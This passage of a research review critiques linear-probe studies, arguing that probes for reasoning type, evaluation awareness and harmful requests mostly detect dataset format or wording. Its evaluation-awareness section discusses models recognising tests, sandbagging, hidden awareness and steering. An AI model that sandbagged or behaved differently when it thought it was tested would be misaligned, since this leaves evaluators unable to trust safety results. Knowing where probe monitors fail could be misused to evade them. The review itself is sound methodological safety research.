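r_i = h_i − (average of h over the tasks in the same dataset)

so the residuals of each dataset average to zero. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The proof works for any convex loss, including the logistic loss of a linear probe. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class's mean vector. If every class has the same mean, the probe's output there is the same for all of them, which is a constant guess. The paper also proves the converse, that a constant guess is optimal only if the means are equal.

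To see what this implies here, suppose that a task's vector is the sum of four parts:

h = m + f + t + noise

Here m is common to all tasks, f depends on the format of the dataset, t depends on the type of reasoning, and the noise averages to zero within each dataset. The average for a dataset is m + f + t, so subtracting it removes t along with f. Probe accuracy then falls to chance whether t is large, small or zero. The same procedure would wrongly suggest that a model doesn't represent parts of speech if every noun in the data came from one newspaper and every verb from another.

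Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the dataset may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. I doubt this would settle the matter. Removing option count would equalise the average of αNLI with the pooled average of the other two benchmarks, but LogiQA and ARC would still differ from each other. A probe would probably still do well, and topic would explain its success just as easily as reasoning.

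Removing response length is also questionable. The model writes its response after the point where the probe reads the prompt, so the length depends on how the model handles the task. If deduction takes longer to write out than abduction, removing length also removes part of a real difference in reasoning.

Even when the label and confound overlap only partly, it matters whether a researcher removes the confound before or after splitting the data. Suppose a researcher subtracts averages computed over all the data and then cross-validates in five equal folds. The residuals of a class sum to zero across all the data, so if its training examples average slightly to one side of zero, its test examples must average four times as far to the other. The probe then learns a direction that is wrong for the test data. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that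 confound regression produced below-chance accuracy, and that this bias disappeared when the regression was done within each fold. Sahoo and colleagues don't say which procedure they used, but their accuracy is at chance rather than below it, so this problem probably had little effect.

The residual test also can't explain the other geometric differences that they attribute to format. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, then took the inverse of the average logarithm of this ratio. The estimates were 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. Subtracting one vector from every point in a class leaves the distances within that class unchanged, so removing dataset averages would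 not remove these differences. They may reflect how varied the texts in each benchmark are, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

### Does the written reasoning differ?

Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in what the model writes. They wrote a short description of each reasoning type, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion. They represented the descriptions and the model's written solutions with the model's last-layer activations, then assigned each solution to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% expected by chance. They interpret this as a sign that the model uses largely the same reasoning strategy for every type.

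With 750 solutions, the standard error of a chance result is about 1.7 points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. The solutions therefore differ between benchmarks in some way. The difference could be in their reasoning or their wording. For example, the αNLI task is about explanations, so its solutions are likely to mention them.

The modest size of the effect is equally hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues don't report testing their method on texts whose reasoning type is known, and similarity between last-layer activations may depend mostly on topic or on which words are likely to come next. Even a perfect method might show low agreement. If the model solves ARC questions by applying known principles, the method should classify those solutions as deduction, and each would count as a disagreement. The 42.5% is therefore weak evidence for a uniform strategy, and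 human ratings of a sample of solutions would help interpret it.

### Steering against random directions

To test for a causal effect, Sahoo and colleagues computed the average activation for each reasoning type and steered the model along the difference between two of these averages. They added this direction at layer 32, at every token position, while the model worked on tasks it had previously got wrong. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 20 random directions of the same length.

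Random-direction controls are valuable because any large enough disturbance can change a model's output. The p-value comes from counting how many random directions do at least as well as the targeted one. If k of N do, then

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Steering in the targeted direction corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, and the random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so p = 6/21 = 0.286. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation between the classes has no functional link to reasoning.

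The experiment is too small to support this. It used at most 15 tasks, and at least 10 if the paper's rule for choosing the number of random directions gave 20. The 40.0% must therefore be 4 of 10 tasks or 6 of 15, about one task more than the random average. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction had to beat all of them to be significant at the usual 5% level. If each random direction corrected each of 15 tasks independently with a probability of 31.7%, the targeted direction would usually have needed at least 9 corrections, or 60%, to beat all 20.

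The outcome Sahoo and colleagues measured is also a poor fit for the hypothesis. There is no reason to expect that making a model reason abductively would improve its answer to a LogiQA question, and 67 of the model's 105 errors were on LogiQA. A model that abandoned its wrong answer to a four-option question and picked another at random would be right a third of the time, close to the 31.7% for random directions. A more relevant outcome is whether steering changes the type of reasoning in the response, but for this they report only that the rates were "comparable", without figures.

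In another experiment, adding two steering directions at once, each towards a different reasoning type, made the output incoherent in 100% of cases, but so did adding random pairs. The strength of a single direction was already set to the highest value that kept the output coherent, so adding a second at the same strength was likely to break it. Because both conditions reached 100%, the comparison can't show whether the choice of directions had an effect.

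Random directions can also be a weak control. Qwen3-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions. If they varied mainly within a 100-dimensional subspace, only about 2% of a random direction's squared length would lie in that subspace. A direction computed from real activations could then have a larger effect simply because later layers respond to that subspace, whatever concept the direction represents. A stricter control would use the difference between the average activations for two unrelated groups of tasks, such as two topics within LogiQA, scaled to the same length.

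Some interventions do have a larger effect than a random control. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing attention heads associated with deduction hurts performance much more than removing random heads, which is better evidence that a model uses particular components for a task. But the test sets include MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, so the heads may matter for more than deduction.

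Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, steered models with clearer success, on tasks that all have the same format. They used 1,280 syllogisms (two-premise arguments) and independently varied whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether it was true in the real world. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting a "validity" direction at late layers flipped nearly all of the model's verdicts. They computed this direction from activations just before the model's answer, grouping examples by the model's own verdicts, so it may have more to do with answering "valid" than with checking logic.

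Their results also show that a probe for validity could be picking up plausibility, even when the arguments share a format. Without any written reasoning, Qwen3-14B correctly accepted 97% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. A direction computed from true and false statements could also flip the model's verdicts on validity. Researchers can test whether a probe is picking up plausibility because validity and plausibility vary separately in this dataset.

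### The same premises under two tasks

To find out whether a model represents reasoning types, researchers need to compare tasks that have the same content and format but require different types of reasoning. Such comparisons are rare even in studies that only measure how accurately models answer. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, found a lack of controlled evaluations of the same models across reasoning types.

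Psychologists have a similar problem with people. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes it as an open question whether deduction and induction are two kinds of mental process or just two kinds of problem. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, gave two groups of 40 students the same eight arguments. The group that judged whether the conclusion was necessarily true given the premises accepted 89% of the valid arguments and 22% of the invalid ones, while the group that judged whether it was plausible accepted 93% and 55%.

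If both groups had judged arguments on the same scale of strength and differed only in strictness, they should have been equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Heit and Rotello measured this ability with d′, the distance between the two kinds of argument in standard deviations. It averaged 1.68 for the first group and 0.93 for the second, and a second experiment with other arguments gave similar values. Both groups judged the same arguments, so topic and layout can't explain the difference, but the instructions might. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* cites an argument that such differences may come from the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible" rather than from different reasoning processes.

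*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a version with language models. It has 216 deduction tasks and 216 abduction tasks, written from the same 27 sets of terms. Each task has three options: a statement, its negation, and "neither". In all eight logical patterns, the deduction and abduction tasks share the same two premises, and "neither" is the right answer in exactly one of the two tasks. The table shows four of the patterns.

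| Premises | What follows? (deduction) | What would explain the second premise? (abduction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are white. | Neither | These balls were in the bag |
| All white things were in the bag. These balls are white. | These balls were in the bag | Neither |
| All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are not white. | These balls were not in the bag | Neither |
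| Nothing that was in the bag is white. These balls are not white. | Neither | These balls were in the bag |

A researcher could give both tasks the same headings and options, so that only the instruction differs. A linear probe would probably still score close to 100%, because attention can carry a trace of the instruction to the last token. Training the probe on some wordings of the instruction and testing it on others that share none of the key words could reduce this problem. A control could use two instructions that differ just as much in wording but require the same reasoning. This is a stricter form of crossing format with the label, which *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does for test prompts.

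These tasks would also allow a much better steering experiment. If a direction switches the model from deduction to abduction, adding it should change the answer to the first example from "neither" to "these balls were in the bag", and cause the opposite kind of change in the second. Random disturbances would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so a fairly small experiment could detect it.

The comparison requires a model that can do both deduction and abduction, but most of the older models that Abe and colleagues tested did badly at abduction. With eight worked examples, GPT-4 scored 95.8% on deduction but 28.7% on abduction, where guessing gives about 33%. Only Llama-3-70B did reasonably well on both, at 84.7% and 75.5%. If one task is harder, a probe might detect difficulty instead of reasoning type, so the comparison should use only premises that the model handles correctly under both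 instructions.

These tasks cover only deduction and abduction, so induction would need additional material. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) describes a way to generate inductive and abductive questions from formal logic. Its benchmark combines both types in each question, so researchers would have to separate them before using the type as a label.

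## Test prompts and ordinary requests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Tests and ordinary requests usually come from different datasets and look different, so probes for evaluation awareness have the same problem as the probes for reasoning types, where each label matched one dataset.

Safety testing relies on a model behaving in a test as it will with real users. A model that recognises a test might refuse harmful requests only during the test. It might also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately answering badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

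Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, yet it spontaneously remarked on being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking the model is also unreliable, because the question itself suggests a test. A reliable probe would detect evaluation awareness without asking the model or relying on its remarks.

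### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They built their main one from two-option questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" They ran each question once with each answer attached and took the vector at the answer letter. The probe's direction is a difference of averages, scaled to length 1:

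w ∝ (average vector for answers that imply a test) − (average vector for the other answers)

The probe scored each new prompt by projecting every token's vector onto w and averaging the results. The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as deployment (real use).

The probe reached its highest AUROC, 0.816, at layer 23. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, one that counted special characters scored 0.598, and a random direction scored 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects evaluation awareness and not a spurious correlation. But these baselines cover only two surface features. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) points out that the tests in this part of SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the other prompts are real user requests. The two groups therefore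 also differ in vocabulary and layout.

Nguyen and colleagues built probes from six training contrasts, and four of them did best at layer 23 or 24. The weakest did best at layer 71, with an AUROC of 0.642. They take this as a sign that late layers represent the distinction less clearly. But probes from that contrast did no better at earlier layers, so the low score may come from poor training data.

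They also applied the main probe to four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classified 37% of one collection as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the others. They warn that models may recognise these tests as artificial. But they noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could score users' maths questions as test-like. So the high rates could mean that the model recognises tests, or only that the probe responds to layout.

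### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, and report that this distance grows with model size as a power law. They excluded the Qwen family because of reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training, but Qwen's scores also did not rise with size, so the exclusion makes the law look more general than it is.

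*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the peak AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The best layer in Qwen 2.5 was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model but 2% of the way through the 14-billion one. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, making it readable in earlier layers.

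The early peak has a simpler explanation. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1, and Manek read the vectors before each layer's attention step. By this numbering, the best "layer" is the token embeddings. At that point, the vector at the answer position depends only on whether the answer letter is A or B. The difference of averages can therefore only be a multiple of

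e_A − e_B

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two letters. (It isn't exactly zero, because 203 training pairs can't divide evenly between the letters.) This direction contains no information about testing. Yet when Manek averaged its scores over the tokens of each SAD prompt, it separated tests from user requests with an AUROC of 0.754. If the layer numbering is right, this result shows how different the two groups of prompts are on the surface, and tells us nothing about how the model represents a test.

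Noël reached a similar conclusion by varying the training prompts. Noël wrapped identical tasks in every pairing of six wordings that presented the task as a test and six that presented it as ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairings, Noël computed a direction and measured how far its best AUROC on SAD was from 0.5. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 for one pairing and −0.82 for another with the same test wording. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. The trends reported by Manek and by Chaudhary and colleagues have opposite signs, and both fall within the range of these correlations.

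Correlations over four points can easily be large by chance, but a wording's trend mostly reproduced on a different half of the SAD prompts. The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A comparison between models with only one wording, as in the earlier studies, is therefore close to meaningless, however many test prompts it uses.

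### Crossing purpose with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose from its format. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four groups of prompts in a 2×2 design:

- Benchmark items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are tests in a test format.
- Opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue, which are tests in a conversational format.
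- First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with language models, which are real requests in a conversational format.
- ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark items, which are real requests in a test format.

The benchmark items had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop the probe from using length, Devbunova sorted the benchmark items into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each, giving 1,076 of each.

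Each rewrite turned a message into a four-option question or a structured word problem. Devbunova left out messages that didn't suit either format and removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake. These answers had partly hidden the effect of format. The probe classified 55–70% of the rewrites as tests before the cleanup and 94–95% afterwards.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's vector. Devbunova trained it only on benchmark items and unaltered ShareGPT messages, the usual contrast, and applied it to the other two groups. Devbunova trained the paired probe on all four groups.

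| Prompts classified as tests | Standard probe, layer 8 | Standard probe, layer 24 | Standard probe, layer 31 | Paired probe, layer 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark items (test) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines (test) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages (real use) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark items (real use) | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 7.2% |

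The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. It labeled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the MuTual lines. From layer 8 to layer 31, its accuracy on the two groups used to train it was close to 100%, and its error rates on the other two groups were just as constant. A depth curve for the usual contrast would therefore be flat and close to 100%, and would not show that the probe fails when format changes.

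The standard probe relied on the benchmark layout rather than the academic tone. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, and the probe classified almost none of them as tests. When the rewrites had both, it classified 88–91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. Researchers who suspect that a probe relies on "style" should therefore vary layout and tone separately, because testing this probe only on formal, free-form requests would have made it look robust.

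These results don't show that the model fails to distinguish a prompt's format from its purpose. Suppose a user asks how to keep bread fresh, and DeepSeek-V3 turns this into a question with options A to D. Most people would take the result for a quiz question, but it is labelled "real use" because of where the text came from, which isn't in the model's input. The MuTual lines are labelled as tests, but without the rest of the dialogue and the answer options, an opening line looks like ordinary conversation, so "not a test" is a reasonable classification.

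The models' own answers support this reading. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, about chance. It correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark items but almost none of the rewritten requests. So the standard probe may be a fair guide to what this model classifies as a test, but it can't show whether the model recognises tests by anything other than their layout.

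Format may also explain why two studies got different results on safety tests. Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified most prompts as tests in three of their four deception collections. Many of the harmful requests are plain instructions, while the deception prompts include scripted scenarios. The studies also used different models and pooling rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

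### What paired training removes

Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the prompts from all four groups and tested it on the rest. For each label, one of the two groups had a benchmark format, so the probe could no longer separate the labels by layout alone. False positives on the rewritten requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying context.

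This conclusion doesn't follow, because every prompt labelled "real use" came from ShareGPT and no prompt labelled "test" did. A probe that detects ShareGPT's topics would get the same result. Memorised content may also have helped the probe, because the rewrites keep the content of the original messages and the study doesn't mention keeping a message and its rewrite on the same side of the split.

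If the prompts in each of the four groups form a tight cluster of activations, Cover's counting result shows that a linear probe can learn any division of the clusters into two labels, whether or not the division corresponds to a concept.

As a control, a researcher could give one label to the benchmark items and the unaltered ShareGPT messages, and the other label to the MuTual lines and the rewrites. These labels correspond to neither purpose nor format. If a probe learns them as well as it learns "test" and "real use", the success of paired training shows only that the four groups are easy to tell apart.

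The 100% score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. An opening line without its question contains nothing that marks it as a test, so a probe that classifies every line correctly is probably detecting the source. The lines are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages, because Devbunova matched length only for the standard contrast.

Paired training fixed the probe's reliance on layout. To find out whether the probe also detects a prompt's purpose, Devbunova could test it on new sources, such as conversational tests that don't come from MuTual and user requests that don't come from ShareGPT. The variation between layers isn't informative, because the false-positive rates of 7.2%, 4.8% and 6.0% would fit six, four and five errors in 83 held-out prompts.

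### Matched pairs and a label from the model

Another way to remove these differences is to train on pairs of prompts that are identical except for a statement about the situation. Hua, Qin and colleagues used 16 such pairs in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. In one prompt the model is told that it is talking to a real user, and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed directions from the same pairs in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They then tried to use these directions to separate real user messages in WildChat, another collection of chats, from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

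The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, and the scores of random directions suggested that this wasn't a general property of the activations. But some layers scored below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models, meaning the direction tended to rank benchmark items as more like real use than the user messages were. In Nemotron-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that.

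Matched training pairs also can't remove a confound from the test data. WildChat and MASK still differ in topic and layout, so a direction can separate them by accident. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with how strongly the model's output indicated awareness of being tested, and the absolute correlation was at most 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. This could mean that the probe doesn't measure recognition, or that models rarely mention what they recognise. At least 93.9% of outputs showed no awareness of being tested.

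To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a label for this by training Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing the test or the symbol in its reasoning. When the researchers stated in the system prompt that the conversation wasn't an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers in every dataset, so it depends on more than question format.

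They then tested whether ten linear probes, all built from the original model, could predict the symbol before the model wrote it. They compared prompts from the same dataset, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the source. Just before the model began to reason, the direction from the 16 matched pairs had a median AUROC of 0.485 across four datasets. The best probe, trained on reasoning that mentioned a test, had a median of 0.661 but was near chance on two of the datasets.

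Even within a dataset, surface features can produce a high score. The matched-pair direction reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. But BBH prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

This is the best test so far of probes for unspoken awareness, and the probes did badly. The result isn't conclusive, because the symbol is only a proxy. It tracked the original model's remarks about exam-like questions but not its remarks about the intent behind a request. The extra training may also have changed the representation that the probes were meant to read.

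### One ability or several

Nayan and colleagues argue that "evaluation awareness" covers several weakly related abilities. They compared six measures across up to 37 open models. The measures included how well a model identifies tests in chat transcripts, how well it does on Devbunova's prompts, and how well a probe separates the SAD prompts. Of the 15 correlations between measures, only one was significant. Models better at identifying tests in transcripts changed their behaviour less when researchers reframed harmful requests (ρ = −0.79).

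Weak correlations can also come from unreliable measures. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

Nayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between the probe score and the recognition of tests in transcripts. This is weak evidence that the two are separate abilities. For probes built from one choice of wording, Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018 across four Qwen models. With a reliability that low, the observed correlation would be only about √0.018 = 0.13 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated and the other measure had no error. That estimate may not apply to the wider range of models that Nayan and colleagues tested, but the scores on Devbunova's prompts are also mostly near chance, so they have little real variation to correlate with anything.

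When they paraphrased the SAD prompts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a logistic regression trained on activations from the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They interpret this as evidence that the model has a representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format. But paraphrasing preserves a prompt's topic, and the SAD tests cover different topics from ordinary user requests, so a probe that detected only topic would still separate the two.

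### Steering that changes behaviour

Steering provides stronger evidence that models use something related to these directions. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints in Python code (notes on the kind of value a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. The model learned to treat any work for a fictional evaluation company as a test. According to the summary in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), steering the model towards deployment made it behave more as it would in real use, even when the prompt still contained a sign of a test.

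Type hints are useful in this experiment because Hua and colleagues knew which behaviour to expect. Type hints also have no obvious connection to safety training, so a general change in the model's caution can't easily explain the effect. But Hua and colleagues had trained the model to associate tests with type hints, so the experiment shows that steering can control a learned response to tests. It does not show that ordinary models have such a response.

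Nguyen and colleagues had much less success with steering in Llama-3.3-70B. Instructions to sandbag cut the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt about deployment recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use this representation to sandbag. The steering may also have been too weak, since they multiplied directions of length 1 by at most 1.

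Donnelly and colleagues steered more strongly, adding vectors about a tenth as long as the activations at six layers. They used the same matched-pair direction that had failed to predict the symbol.

| Dataset in Donnelly and colleagues | AUROC for predicting the symbol | Answers with the symbol, unsteered | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
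| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On the first three datasets, the direction was useless for detection but effective for steering. This is the reverse of the more familiar case, in which a probe decodes information that the model doesn't use. The two results are compatible. For an unsteered prompt, the score along a direction v is

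v · h = (part due to recognising a test) + (part due to everything else in the prompt)

If topic and wording cause most of the variation in this score, the AUROC will be near 0.5. Steering adds the same amount along v to every prompt's activations, and later layers can respond to that change even if the natural differences between prompts along v are mostly noise. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant.

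Steering a model along a direction does not always have the effect that the direction's name suggests. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply more often. But when they told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. If the direction represented a belief about being tested, the two interventions should have had similar effects, unless this model differs from the average.

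Feng and colleagues investigated whether a direction for evaluation awareness overlaps with one for refusal. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they identified the MLP hidden units whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these units at their average activity outside such sentences. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in answers whose reasoning had never mentioned a test, and the loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the overall drop in refusals.

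When the intervention was repeated without changing the MLP output along the refusal direction, the model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned. So about half of the fall in refusals came from the units' direct effect on refusal, which would have lowered the refusal rate regardless of any change in evaluation awareness. The other half might reflect such a change, or the units' overlap with other directions that affect refusal.

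## Whether probes for harmful requests read wording or meaning

Using a linear probe to detect harmful requests before a model answers them takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Researchers usually train these probes on one dataset of harmful requests and another of ordinary ones, so a probe can separate the classes by wording, much as layout separated test prompts from user requests in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, concluded that these probes detect phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Their experiments are good evidence that this is true of their own probes, but weak evidence that no linear probe can detect harmfulness.

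### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They took the last token's vector at the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Logistic regression gave similar results.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested each probe on three unseen datasets. Dolly contains only ordinary prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

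| Harmful training data | Held-out prompts, same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of what the prompts requested. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

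Sentence form could explain this. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval are mostly questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands such as "Write a tutorial". Dolly has many questions. A probe that detected questions would do well on the training datasets, miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, and flag part of Dolly. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a classifier that only checks for a question mark would show how much of the pattern sentence form accounts for.

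They also compared three layers, using Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval for training and AdvBench as the new dataset.

| Accuracy in Wang and colleagues | Same datasets: first layer | Middle | Last | AdvBench: first layer | Middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
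| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

On familiar data, these three points look like the usual early rise and plateau. Accuracy is already 94–98% after one layer, when the last token can have received little more than a bag of words from the rest of the prompt. The same probes miss more than half of AdvBench at every depth, so the curve on familiar data does not by itself show that the models recognise harm almost immediately and preserve the result.

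Wang and colleagues take the similar failure at all three layers as further evidence that probes rely on superficial patterns, but the failure doesn't show that later layers lack a better signal. If phrasing already separates the training classes, minimizing the training loss does little to favor a direction for harmfulness, even at a layer where one exists. Safety training doesn't seem to cause the failure, because probes on the base versions of these three models detected 33–47% of AdvBench, about as much as probes on the instruction-tuned versions.

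### Word counts and harmless rewrites

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the words or short word sequences in a prompt. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so vocabulary is nearly enough to solve the task. The probes don't necessarily use vocabulary, but their 98% accuracy can't show that they use anything else.

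*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) expresses this limit in terms of information. Let h be the activations, Y the label and S the surface features of the text. The information that h provides about Y beyond S satisfies

I(h; Y | S) ≤ H(Y | S)

where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once S is known. If surface features nearly determine the label, the right-hand side is close to zero, and no probe result on that dataset can show that the activations contain more. The study applied this test to benchmarks for detecting breaches of regulations. In one of them, the text of each case states the outcome, such as a fine. Deleting that statement lowered average detection only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the case also gave the label away.

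*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that safety information is linearly separable. Even without a vocabulary confound, the score would be poor evidence of linear separability, because the probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of the model's vectors has 4,097.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests and harmless instructions from either Alpaca or Dolly, then applied them to the rewrites. Accuracy on the originals was at least 98.6%, but the probes still classified 63–92% of the harmless rewrites as harmful. The sentence form was therefore usually enough for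 the probes to classify a request as harmful, even without the dangerous words.

When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes depend on phrasing. The result supports that view, but all the paraphrased prompts were harmless, so a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would score 100%. The experiment lacks a control in which the original harmful requests are paraphrased in the same way. Phrasing would explain nearly everything if the probe stopped flagging those requests too, but if it still flagged them, it would have to be using something else as well.

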